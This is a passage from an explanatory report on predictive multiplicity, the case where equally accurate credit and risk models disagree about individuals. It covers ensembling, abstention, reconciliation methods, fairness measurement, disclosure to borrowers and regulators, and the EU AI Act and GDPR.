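If D defaults, the three models have an average squared error of 0.33, while their average score has an error of 0.27. If she repays, the figures are 0.29 and 0.23. The improvement is 0.06 either way because it equals the variance of the models' scores, which doesn't depend on the outcome. Averaging therefore helps most where the models disagree most. But the best single model may still have a lower error than the average score, and a lower error in the scores doesn't guarantee more accurate yes-or-no outputs.

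A majority vote applies the cutoff to each model's score, then counts the verdicts. With an odd number of models, this is the same as comparing the middle score with the cutoff, so one extreme score matters less than it does in an average. Voting and averaging give D different verdicts only if the cutoff lies between her middle score of 0.45 and her average of 0.48. At a cutoff of 0.47, for example, she would be approved by majority vote but not by averaging.

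Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, compared several ways of getting one prediction from many models. For each of four datasets, they trained a varied pool of models and kept the 25 with the lowest Brier scores. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with averaging.

| Method | Census income | COMPAS | Mobility | Travel time |
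|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +0.07 | +0.12 | −0.76 | −0.54 |
| Single best model | +0.37 | +0.43 | −0.06 | +2.61 |
| Random model for each person | −0.95 | −3.29 | −1.17 | −4.16 |

Neither averaging nor voting was reliably more accurate than using the best model. A lender that combines models should therefore do it for consistency, since it may gain no accuracy. Combining models may need only modest computing power, since Frohnapfel and colleagues found that a fairly small but varied set of models was enough to estimate ambiguity.

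Both methods still return a single verdict, which hides the disagreement between the models. An applicant to whom all three models gave 0.48 would get the same average as D and the same approval, and the output would not show that one model had classified D as a likely defaulter. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, warn that combining models can mask multiplicity in this way and make an algorithm harder to challenge. The lender can avoid this by recording the vote or the range of scores along with the verdict.

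Combining models does not remove the arbitrary choice either, because a verdict can still depend on which models the lender combines. If the lender adds a fourth model that gives D 0.60, her average rises to 0.51 and she loses the loan, while the vote becomes a tie. When the lender combines many models from the same training procedure, adding one more rarely changes a person's verdict unless the vote on them is close.

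### Abstaining when the vote is close

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) describes a voting method that gives no answer when the models are too evenly split. The developer trains n models that differ in some random respect, such as the seed, and collects their verdicts on a person. A statistical test then calculates the probability that n fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly. If that probability is at most α, usually a small value such as 5%, the ensemble returns the majority verdict, and otherwise it abstains.

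The method estimates the output that most models would give if the developer could train every model that the procedure might produce. For any person, the chance that the ensemble returns the opposite of that majority output is at most α. If the ensemble abstains on a share β of people, two such ensembles give different outputs for at most 2(α + β) of them, counting cases where only one abstains. With α at 5% and β at 3%, that is 16%. Results were much better in tests on seven datasets, where ensembles of ten models never gave opposite outputs and mostly abstained on 1% to 5% of cases. However, the models differed only in their random seeds or in a single training record, so the tests don't cover the larger changes that come from new training data.

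Cooper and colleagues also let an ensemble abstain, but their rule uses self-consistency. The ensemble returns the majority verdict only if the chance that two of its models agree about the person reaches a chosen minimum, 0.75 in their experiments. The two rules behave very differently as the number of models grows:

| Models | Votes needed for a verdict, coin-toss test at 5% | Votes needed, self-consistency of 0.75 |
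|---|---|---|
| 3 | always abstains | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 61 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 532 | 854 |

With 1,000 models, the coin-toss test accepts a majority of only about 53%, because that is enough to be confident which output most models would give. The self-consistency rule still requires about 85%. Cooper and colleagues object that selective ensembles don't address the arbitrariness that concerns them. As the table shows, a person whom 47% of models would have treated differently gets a stable verdict from a large selective ensemble, even though the individual models disagree as much as before.

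The stricter rule abstains far more often. With random forests trained on the COMPAS data, nearly half of the defendants would fall below 0.75. Models also make more errors on the cases where an ensemble abstains. For the census income data, individual random forests had an average error rate of 17%. The ensemble's error rate was 8% on the cases it answered, while the error rate on the rest was close to 40%. If a human reviewer has a lower error rate on those remaining cases, passing them to the reviewer reduces errors.

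To reduce abstentions, Cooper and colleagues tried "super ensembling", in which each voter is itself a majority vote of many models. On the census data, this raised the error rate among answered cases from 8% to 14%, still below the 17% for single models. But the extra agreement can hide disagreement among the underlying models. Suppose 60% of models would deny a borrower. Two of them agree about her only 52% of the time, so an ordinary ensemble abstains. If each voter is instead the majority of 101 independently drawn models, about 98% of voters deny her. Two voters then agree about 96% of the time, and the ensemble returns "deny", although 40% of the underlying models would approve her.

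When an ensemble abstains, someone still has to decide the case. Meyer and colleagues observe that research on abstaining systems rarely explains what happens next, and that a lender who takes no action on an application has in effect denied it. An ensemble that abstains therefore needs a reviewer with the time and authority to approve the loan. Abstaining also can't catch a mistake that all the models share, as the medical ensembles described earlier showed.

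### Unfairness that averages away

Cooper and colleagues also used their ensembles to question how researchers measure discrimination. Fairness researchers often train a few models and compare error rates between demographic groups. Cooper and colleagues instead trained several million models, of five types, on recidivism, credit and census data and on US mortgage records. For 2017 alone, the mortgage data had 244,107 records for New York and 576,978 for Texas. The table gives the gap in error rates between two groups, in percentage points.

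| Data and groups | Error | Single models, on average | Ensemble | Super ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, men and women | missed positives | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages, Hispanic and non-Hispanic | missed positives | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| COMPAS, white and non-white | false alarms | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Most gaps were small even without any method for making the models fairer. The census income data was one of two exceptions. Each group's error rate varied widely from model to model, so a researcher who trained only a few models could find a large gap by chance. Cooper and colleagues conclude that most measurements of unfairness on these datasets disappear after accounting for arbitrariness.

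Most of the improvement comes from looking at many models, since the gaps for mortgages and COMPAS were already small before any ensemble abstained, and the ordinary ensemble slightly widened both. The ensemble columns also exclude everyone on whom the system abstained. In the census data, the ensemble abstained more often on men. Cooper and colleagues consider this arguably better than giving one group more arbitrary decisions, but the smaller gap then describes only the easier cases.

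This result comes from research models, so like the others it doesn't show that the COMPAS tool courts use is fair. Equal error rates can also coexist with very unequal approval rates. Cooper and colleagues say they are not dismissing concerns about fairness, but their result is a good reason to distrust a gap measured on a handful of models.

### Chance and the benefit of the doubt

A lender could draw one of the models at random for each applicant. D would then get the loan with probability two-thirds, and an applicant whom every model rejects would have no chance. On average, the lender gets the accuracy of a typical model, which explains why random choice did worst in the comparison by Haghighat and colleagues. Two people with identical records can also get opposite decisions, and a rejected applicant can try again. If the lender drew a new model each time, D would have a 96% chance of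 at least one approval in three attempts. The lender could prevent this by using the same model whenever an applicant reapplies.

Using the most favorable verdict is the only remedy which guarantees that nobody is turned down if any model in the set would have approved them. However, it leads to more mistakes in the person's favor, as does Singh and Castillo's lowest-risk rule for Catalan prisoners. It also can't work where places are limited, since a lender with money for 100 loans can't approve everyone whom at least one model would approve.

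In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) suggest that an institution can be this generous if models disagree about only a few people. They imagine Kasey, one of the 1% of people on whom two models still disagree. An institution could refer him to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is best for him, but it couldn't do the same for half the population. Their main contribution is a procedure for making such cases rare.

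### Correcting the models until they agree

The procedure, Reconcile, relies on the fact that two models can't both be right if they predict different average rates for the same group. Suppose one model predicts an average default rate of 25% for a group of borrowers and another predicts 65%. Although nobody can observe a single borrower's true probability of default, anyone can count how many borrowers in the group defaulted. Whatever the count, at least one model must be off by 20 percentage points or more.

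The developer chooses ε, the smallest difference in scores that matters, and α, the share of people on whom such differences are tolerable. The developer also needs fresh data that neither model has seen in training. The procedure then repeats these steps:

1. Find everyone whose two scores differ by more than ε. If they make up less than α of all people, stop.
2. Divide them into those to whom the first model gives the higher score and those to whom the second does.
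3. In each group, compare each model's average score with the share of people who had the outcome.
4. Find the model and group for which the size of the group times the squared gap is largest, and add the gap to all of that model's scores in the group.

Models 1 and 2 give D scores of 0.20 and 0.80. Suppose ε is 0.20, α is 2%, and among 2,000 past borrowers, Model 2's score is more than 0.20 above Model 1's for 100, while Model 1's is never more than 0.20 above Model 2's. In this group of 100, Model 1's scores average 0.25, Model 2's average 0.65, and 56 people defaulted, a rate of 0.56. Model 1's average is off by 0.31 and Model 2's by 0.09, so all of Model 1's scores in the group rise by 0.31. Its score for D goes from 0.20 to 0.51.

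The models now disagree about only 50 borrowers, who are like D. Model 2's average score for them is 0.78, Model 1's is now 0.53, and 26 (52%) defaulted. This time Model 2 is further off, so the procedure lowers its scores for these borrowers by 0.26, which takes D's from 0.80 to 0.54. The procedure stops if fewer than 40 borrowers still have scores more than 0.20 apart.

Each correction makes a model more accurate. It lowers the Brier score by the group's share of the population times the squared gap, which is 0.05 × 0.31², or about 0.005, for the first correction above. Roth and colleagues prove that there is always a sizable correction to make. If a share α of people are in disagreement, one of the two groups contains at least α/2 of the population. The models' averages in that group differ by more than ε, so one of them is off by at least ε/2. The product of the share and the squared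 gap is then at least αε²/8. The procedure rounds its corrections, which could halve the gain, so the guarantee is as follows, with B₁ and B₂ for the original Brier scores:

- each correction lowers a model's Brier score by at least αε²/16;
- the procedure stops after at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) corrections;
- at the end, the two scores differ by more than ε for less than a share α of people.

With real data, the guarantee also has a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. The amount of data needed is roughly proportional to 1/(α³ε²), however complex the models are, so halving α, the tolerable share of disagreement, takes about eight times as much data.

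Roth and colleagues conclude that two models can't be equally accurate, substantially different and impossible to improve at the same time. In their view, multiplicity arises because developers restrict themselves to one kind of model, such as linear classifiers or small decision trees. A corrected model usually no longer belongs to that kind. Because the groups are defined by the disagreement between the two models, the lender also has to run Model 2 to score a new applicant with the corrected Model 1. A simple points table that staff could read would then need a list of exceptions.

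Models can meet this guarantee of agreement and still be wrong. Roth and colleagues compare a world where the chance of rain is 50% every day with one where God chose the rainy days in advance by a fair lottery. No one could tell the two apart from records of past rain. Two forecasters who both say 50% every day agree perfectly, even if each day's weather was already decided.

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues were the first to implement the procedure. On five datasets, including COMPAS and German credit, it converged quickly and made pairs of models almost identical in all their predictions. They also combined a whole set of models by applying it to one after another. The combined model stays accurate if at least one of the original models was accurate, whereas many poor models can make an average inaccurate. It also stays accurate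 for a minority group that only one model predicts well, if the group is large enough.

Roth and colleagues also describe how outsiders could use the idea to challenge a model. An institution would set aside data for testing challenges, and anyone could name a group for which the model's average prediction looks wrong. If the group is large enough and the data confirm the error, the institution corrects the model. Otherwise it rejects the challenge. The same data can be used to test a very large number of challenges. But an applicant can't win a challenge with her own case alone, because the data can only reveal errors in the average prediction for a group.

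### Similar scores, different decisions

After reconciliation, Models 1 and 2 give D scores of 0.51 and 0.54, and Model 3 still gives her 0.45. All three scores are now within 0.20 of one another, so the procedure makes no further corrections for D. But the models still conflict at a cutoff of 0.50. Two now deny her the loan and one approves it, whereas the majority approved it before.

Du and colleagues proved that the corrections can even make decisions worse. In a simplified version of their example, half the patients are type 1 and never have the disease, half are type 2 and always have it, and doctors treat anyone with a score above 0.50.

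| | Type 1 (healthy) | Type 2 (ill) | Brier score | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | type 2 |
| Second model | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | both |
| First model after correction | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | both |

The first model's average score is 0.30, but half the patients are ill, so the procedure adds 0.20 to both of its scores. The two models now agree exactly and the first has a better Brier score, but it makes two wrong decisions instead of one. Both models are very poor, but the example shows that a smaller squared error doesn't guarantee better decisions.

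Du and colleagues' method, ReDCal, finds groups for which the two models lead to different actions. It corrects one model's average score in those groups, then adjusts that model until, among the people assigned each action, its average predictions match the outcomes. Du and colleagues prove that conflicts over actions become rare and that the loss from the decisions hardly rises. In tests on photographs of skin lesions, ReDCal led to treatment decisions with lower loss than Reconcile did, but improved the Brier score by less.

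However, ReDCal counts a conflict only if, by at least one model's score, the expected costs of the two decisions differ by more than a margin the developer sets. If each error costs 1, the difference is 0.10 for a score of 0.45 and 0.08 for a score of 0.54. A margin of 0.10 would therefore leave D's remaining conflict unresolved, and her loan would still depend on which model the lender uses.

### Reconciling a whole Rashomon set

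In January 2026, Haghighat and colleagues extended reconciliation to a whole set of models. Their method repeatedly takes the pairs of models that disagree most and finds which model in each pair does worse where the two differ. It then moves that model's scores partly toward the actual outcomes and partly toward the original average of all the models. It keeps a correction only if the model's Brier score in that region improves by at least a set amount. Across the four datasets, the share of people for whom two models' scores differed by more than 0.05 fell by 91% to nearly 100%. Accuracy ranged from 0.7% lower to 2.6% higher than with averaging.

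These reductions are impressive, but some of the agreement comes from pulling models toward their average, which adds no new evidence about the people being scored. The study also measures disagreement only by comparing scores, so it doesn't show how many people still had conflicting yes-or-no verdicts.

The researchers combined this with two other methods. Local patching looks at about five past cases most similar to a person's and shifts a model's score if the model mostly erred in one direction on them. On its own, local patching reduced accuracy on all four datasets, by up to 4.2%, perhaps because five cases are too few. But it can correct a bias that all the models share, which reconciliation can't detect because the models don't disagree.

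Outlier correction changes the data instead. If someone in the training data defaulted despite a very low average score from the models, the method relabels that person as having repaid, and the developer can then retrain the models. Ana, from the earlier example, defaulted after all five models had scored her at 0.30 or less, with an average of 0.22. If the threshold for relabeling were 0.25, the method would erase her default from the training data. This would make the models more likely to agree, but if all five misjudge borrowers like Ana, the lender would have discarded evidence of the error. Outlier correction did not consistently reduce disagreement by itself, so a lender has little reason to take this risk.

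### Which remedies people consider fair

Researchers proposed all these remedies without asking the people affected. Meyer and colleagues surveyed 358 US adults, each of whom considered one of eight uses of AI, such as detecting tumors, selecting people for tax audits or upgrading airline seats. The participants learned that two AI systems agreed with human experts equally often but sometimes disagreed with each other. They then chose one remedy from each of eight pairs.

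Participants chose a human expert 79.5% of the time when that was one of the two options, more than any other remedy. They chose a random outcome only 27.9% of the time. Training a more complex model was fairly popular. Keeping the original model's decision was generally unpopular, but participants still preferred it to a random outcome. They preferred a human more strongly when the stakes were high. They usually avoided options that cost extra, but cost made no significant difference for tumor detection, access to preventive care and job probation.

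The dislike of chance conflicts with several philosophers' view that a lottery is a fair way to distribute something scarce. It is also slightly puzzling, because someone who encounters a system only once can't tell a random choice from the output of a model that the developer picked arbitrarily. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may value predictability, or may assume that machine learning could find a better answer than a coin toss. However, when participants answered an open question before seeing the list of remedies, they often suggested chance for airline upgrades.

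Learning about multiplicity did not significantly change how fair people considered the systems overall. They rated the outcomes slightly lower and the use of AI slightly higher. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and no participants were told that models disagreed about their own case. They also weren't told how often human experts disagree with one another, so the survey shows that people trust experts with these cases, but not that experts would decide them more consistently.

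Human review is also expensive if the models disagree about a large share of people. Meyer and colleagues suggest combining models first and sending only the cases that remain ambiguous to a human. This resembles super ensembling and carries the same risk. The borrower whom 60% of models would deny no longer looks ambiguous after voting, so no human would see her application.

### Consistency and exclusion everywhere

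A consistent answer can harm people if many institutions use it. Meyer and colleagues summarize an argument by the philosophers Creel and Hellman about hiring. Each employer may have arbitrary criteria, but an applicant rejected by one can try another. If every employer uses the same software, they all reject the same applicants for the same arbitrary reasons.

Voting can have this effect even if the lenders never share software. Suppose that 60% of equally accurate models would reject Una and 40% would reject Val, and both apply to five lenders. If each lender independently trains one model, the chance that all five reject Una is about 8%, and the chance that all five reject Val is about 1%. If each lender instead takes the majority vote of very many models, all five reject Una and approve Val. The lenders reject half of the applications on average either way, but with voting, all the rejected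 applications are Una's.

By assuming independence, this example probably makes the single models look better than they would in practice. Ganesh and colleagues note that developers often follow the same conventions, such as using a popular type of model without checking that it suits the task, and that even a few shared components can make different systems produce the same outcomes. The hospital study by Jain and colleagues likewise found qualified patients whom none of the models selected. Random choice would not help these patients, because it can only produce decisions that at least one model in the set would make.

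Reconciliation also makes lenders' decisions more alike, but it is better justified. If the corrections rest on how people like Una repaid, five rejections reflect evidence that any of the lenders could check. A majority vote among models is a weaker reason to reject someone everywhere, since the majority may reflect only how developers usually train models. When the evidence about someone remains divided, using the most favorable verdict avoids rejection by every lender. Deliberate randomness does too, and Ganesh and colleagues list it as one response to the problem.

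The value of keeping some variation between models depends on whether a person can apply elsewhere. If a loan applicant can go to five lenders, differences between their models give her a real chance of being approved by one after another rejects her. A supplier whose software serves all five therefore has the strongest reason to preserve some variation. A prisoner seeking parole can apply to only one prison service, so inconsistent models provide no second chance, and the service loses little by making its decisions consistent.

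## Disclosing model disagreement

An institution can keep using a single model and still disclose when equally accurate models disagree, but different audiences need separate disclosures. Regulators and buyers need to know how common the disagreement is. The official handling a case needs to know whether the models disagree about the person concerned, and that person needs to know whether the decision is worth contesting.

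### One loan, three disclosures

Suppose a software company sells a lender a model that estimates the probability of default, and the lender denies a loan when the estimate is 0.50 or higher. The company has kept 40 other models with error rates within one percentage point of this one's. It tests all 41 on 2,000 past borrowers. The lender then runs the model on a new applicant, Iris, and gets an estimate of 0.56 and the output "deny".

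The company could give regulators and buyers this statement:

> In a test on 2,000 past borrowers with a cutoff of 0.50, our model misclassified 22%. We compared it with 40 models of similar accuracy, trained on new samples of the data with varied settings. For 23% of borrowers (38% of those under 25 and 20% of the rest), at least one of these models gave the opposite prediction to ours. No single model differed from ours on more than 9% of borrowers. For 6% of borrowers, more than 30% of the models gave the less common prediction. Our model misclassified 45% of this group and 21% of everyone else.

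A regulator can see from this that the choice of model matters most for young borrowers. A lender buying the model can estimate how many cases it would need to review. If it receives 50,000 applications a year and its applicants resemble the test borrowers, it would review about 11,500 cases if it checked every one without a unanimous vote, or about 3,000 if it checked only the most divided 6%. The statement describes how the company searched because a narrower search would have produced smaller figures. A lender with a different cutoff or different customers would need new figures.

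The loan officer can't tell from these figures whether Iris is in the 6%. Her file could show:

> The model's output is to deny this loan. Its score is 0.56, above the 0.50 cutoff. Of 41 equally accurate models, 23 deny the loan and 18 approve it, with scores from 0.31 to 0.68. In tests, the model was wrong for 45% of borrowers whose results were this divided. Check income and existing debts before deciding. You may still approve this loan.

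The officer can now ask Iris for a payslip or overrule the verdict. The file gives the range of scores because the vote alone doesn't show how far apart they are. The vote is also only an estimate, based on 41 models. If the company could train as many models as it liked, the share approving Iris would probably be between 29% and 59%, so the officer shouldn't treat 23 to 18 as a real majority. With only five models, the uncertainty would be almost three times as large.

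If the officer still refuses, the lender could write to Iris:

> We have declined your application. Our computer model estimated a 56% chance that you would not repay, and we decline at 50% or more. We also ran 40 other models that predict about equally well overall. Of the 41, 18 would have approved your loan. A loan officer reviewed your file and decided to refuse. If you send us recent payslips or tell us about a mistake in your records, a different officer will look at your application again.

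Iris can use the letter to decide whether to appeal or try another lender. The reasons for refusal that US law requires would not show her that other models disagreed, because they explain only the model the lender used. An applicant whom all 41 models reject would do better to look for mistakes in her records, since none of the other models would have approved her.

Iris can't check the vote herself, though. A lender could make its refusals look firmer by keeping only models that resemble its own, and detecting this requires access to the models and data. The letter is therefore only as trustworthy as the search described in the first statement, which a regulator can inspect.

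### The argument from the EU AI Act

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that European law already calls for something like the note in Iris's file. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers that develop high-risk AI systems and on deployers that use them. In the example, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. High-risk uses include credit scoring and some assessments of a person's risk of reoffending.

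Frohnapfel and colleagues start with Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" without defining accuracy. When the European Commission asked for technical standards, it explained that accuracy meant a system's capability to perform its task, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. The researchers conclude that providers have to measure performance more broadly than by the share of correct outputs on a dataset.

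Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, and Annex IV lists its contents, including the system's accuracy for "specific persons". Article 13, which covers the instructions that the provider gives to deployers, also mentions performance regarding specific persons. Frohnapfel and colleagues infer from this that an overall performance figure is not enough.

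They admit that the Act gives no criteria for choosing these persons. They also doubt that a provider's tests on particular individuals would be very informative about the people a deployer later judges. They propose instead that the provider supply a tool that calculates the conflict ratio, the share of models that give the minority output, for every new case. When the ratio is high, the deployer should involve a human or reconsider whether to use the system.

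Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that deployers could store the alternative models, since a small but varied set is enough. The provider has the training data, so in practice it would probably have to train these models, and it would have to replace them whenever it updates the main model.

### Specific persons or groups of persons

The official wording supports this argument less than the paper's quotations suggest. Both quotations have an ellipsis after "specific persons". The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the missing words are "or groups of persons". Other phrases also limit the duties.

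| Provision | What it asks for | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV, point 3 | accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons", in documents for authorities | "or groups"; Annex IV applies "as applicable to the relevant AI system" |
| Article 13(3) | performance regarding the same persons or groups, in instructions for deployers | "or groups"; "when appropriate" |
| Article 14(4) | human overseers who can interpret an output and decide not to use it | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
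| Article 15 | appropriate accuracy and consistent performance; declared accuracy metrics | does not mention persons or groups |

On an ordinary reading of "or", a provider that reports accuracy by age group and sex has done what Annex IV requires. The timing supports this reading, because a provider has to write the technical documentation before it puts the system on the market, when it can't know that Iris will apply. Article 15 requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life, but it doesn't require the system's outputs to match those a different system would have given.

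Articles 13 and 14 offer a better basis for case-level reporting, although Frohnapfel and colleagues rely on Article 14 only in passing. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret an output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to disregard its output "in any particular situation". A loan officer who knows only the overall error rate cannot tell when to do so. But neither article mentions alternative models, so this argument rests on their purpose, and a provider could answer that a score and a well-trained officer are enough.

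Group figures let a regulator check whether a system works worse for young borrowers, but they help Iris's loan officer much less, even if Iris is under 25. In the example, the models disagree about 38% of borrowers in that age group, and her age doesn't show whether she is one of them.

Using smaller groups does not solve this. Suppose the true error rate in a group is 22%. With 400 past borrowers, the company can estimate it to within about four percentage points. With four borrowers who closely resemble Iris, the margin is about 40 points. The company cannot measure an error rate for Iris alone, because she has only one outcome and nobody knows it yet.

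The conflict ratio avoids this problem because it doesn't use outcomes, but that also means it doesn't measure accuracy. All five models misjudged Ana, the borrower in the earlier example, so her conflict ratio was zero. A provider that reported this as her "degree of accuracy" would have given the lender false confidence.

A provider could combine the two by grouping people according to how much the models disagree about them. The statement to regulators does this by reporting an error rate of 45% for the most divided cases. This fits the wording of Annex IV because it is a measured accuracy for a group of persons. It also helps the loan officer, who can use the stored models to check whether Iris belongs to that group. With 120 test borrowers in the group, the 45% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

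Group figures can depend on which model the developer chose. Broden, Simson and Kern (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, used German employment records to predict who would stay unemployed for a long time. They varied design decisions to build 900 versions of the prediction process, and compared groups defined by gender and nationality. Each version gave each person a set of possible outcomes, calibrated so that the sets should include the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

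For minority groups, the sets could systematically miss the true outcome more often than intended. Design decisions affected how uncertain the predictions were for each group, and versions with less uncertainty did not necessarily include the true outcome often enough for every group. A provider that reports group figures from one version can therefore make a system look fairer than its close alternatives. Regulators would learn more from the range of group figures across the stored models.

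The Act thus allows case-level reporting and gives some reasons for it, but does not clearly require it. Articles 11 and 13 also cover only what providers tell authorities and deployers, so they would not entitle Iris to her letter even if a court accepted everything Frohnapfel and colleagues say about them.

### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

Providers do not have to comply with these articles yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties:

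| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many existing systems have more time to comply. If a lender's system is on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A prison service could therefore use an unchanged risk tool without these duties until then, while a private lender could do so indefinitely.

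The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a standard the EU has officially recognized can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in May 2023. They missed the original April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025.

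So far, only the standard on quality management has this status. It took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. The standard on accuracy is at a much earlier stage. DIN, the German standards body, lists 4 August 2026 as the start of the project in its *AI trustworthiness framework*. In July, the parts on transparency and human oversight were also still drafts, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government.

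The accuracy standard could determine whether providers ever report model disagreement. It could require them to test alternative models, or define accuracy for groups in a way that makes such tests unnecessary. Outsiders may find it hard to follow this choice. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, called for more openness about how these standards are made. Until a standard settles this, providers will have to decide for themselves when reporting on specific persons is "appropriate".

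### When a score counts as a decision

One obvious way to disclose more is to replace the verdict with a score, but European data protection law already applies and affects this option. A credit agency might send lenders only the 0.56, or the range from 0.31 to 0.68, instead of "deny". It could then say that it merely supplies information and that the lenders decide.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a similar defense in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders estimates of how likely people are to make their payments. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores in general, but kept the details secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

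The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The Court ruled that calculating the score can itself be such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan.

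The Court was concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because the person would have no one to ask for an explanation. The agency would not have to explain its automated decision-making, and the lender usually couldn't explain a score that the agency had calculated.

Article 22 allows automated decisions in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents. The person must then be able to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. An agency can't avoid these obligations just by reporting a score instead of the word "deny". If every lender refuses applicants with scores of 0.50 or above, a score of 0.56 has the same effect as "deny".

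Sending a range instead of a single score changes the legal position only if it changes how lenders behave. A lender that applies its usual cutoff to the midpoint of Iris's range, about 0.50, still relies heavily on the agency's calculation. A lender that responds to the wide range by asking for more documents, and sometimes approves people like Iris, relies on it less. The judgment does not specify how often lenders must depart from a score before they no longer "draw strongly" on it.

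It also contains nothing about equally accurate models. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated decision about them. It suggested that an agency might explain a result by showing how different personal data would have changed it. Iris could then learn how a higher income would have changed her score, but not how another model would have scored her with the same income. The right to human intervention may be more useful to her, since a reviewer who knows how the 41 models classified her has a reason to look beyond the score.

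### Do people decide better with more information?

The case-level note is useful only if officials respond to it sensibly. Suppose two models each classify 80 of 100 applicants correctly and disagree on 20. Exactly one model is right in each disagreement, and the models are equally accurate, so each is right on 10 of those 20. They agree on the other 80 and are right on 70 of them, or 87.5%. An official who knows when the models disagree should trust a verdict more when they agree, and treat it as right only half the time when they don't.

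Experiments on related kinds of uncertainty show that disclosing it doesn't always improve people's decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people use census data and an AI's help to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Showing people the AI's confidence helped them judge when to trust it, but did not significantly improve their decisions. The researchers suggested that, to decide better, people also need knowledge that the AI lacks.

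That would apply to lending too. If the models are split on 20 applicants and the verdict is right for 10, an officer who sees only the same data may also be right about 10. Warning her then changes only the time she spends on these cases. If payslips help her get 14 right, the warning leads to four more correct decisions. The note in Iris's file therefore tells the officer what to check.

Showing a model's uncertainty can also increase trust in its prediction when it should reduce it. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020), McGrath, Mehta and colleagues asked 190 people to estimate apartment rents with help from a model. Some participants also saw how the model's probability was spread over possible rents. Their estimates were closer to the model's than those of people who saw only its prediction, even when the spread was wide and should have made them more cautious. A loan officer who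 sees that Iris's scores run from 0.31 to 0.68 might likewise take the extra detail as a sign of quality.

Other studies found benefits. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2024) reported that people made better decisions when they saw well-calibrated uncertainty for each case than when they saw only the AI's prediction. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reported a randomized trial in which people were more accurate when the AI listed more possible answers for harder cases than when every list had the same length.

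How much such lists help also depends on the difficulty of the task. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared them with simpler displays of the AI's top guesses. For easy images, the lists were no better and sometimes worse. They helped more with images unlike those the AI was trained on, especially when the lists were short.

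Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) came closest to testing disagreement between models. In *Does More Advice Help?*, they showed people an AI's recommendation together with a second opinion from another person or another AI. With either kind of second opinion, people followed wrong recommendations less often but also rejected right ones more often.

These effects can cancel out. Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without a second opinion, an official rejects 5 of the AI's 20 wrong answers and 5 of its 80 right ones, so she decides 80 cases correctly. With a second opinion, she rejects 10 of the wrong answers but also 12 of the right ones, so she catches twice as many of the AI's mistakes but decides only 78 cases correctly.

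Disclosure can affect groups unequally too. Broden and colleagues report that, according to Cresswell and colleagues, requiring lists of possible answers to include the true answer equally often for every group can increase disparities in the resulting decisions. One group may get longer lists, which may make officials more cautious and lead them to deny that group opportunities more often. If models disagree most about applicants under 25, a note about disagreement could have the same effect. A lender should therefore compare how often officers overrule the system in each direction for each group.

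None of these experiments gave loan officers, judges or doctors the votes of a Rashomon set in real cases, so they can't show whether the note about Iris would improve lending. But they give a lender reason to test the note on past applications with known outcomes before relying on it. The lender could also test when officers should see the vote. Lu and colleagues found that people who chose when to ask for another person's opinion sometimes followed fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones.

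## Whether disagreement should block a yes-or-no output

A system could withhold its yes-or-no output when equally accurate models disagree too much about a person, which is stricter than giving the output with a warning about the disagreement. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that institutions not rely on automated decisions in such cases. Marx and colleagues suggest that an institution might ignore the prediction for that person, or not deploy the model at all.

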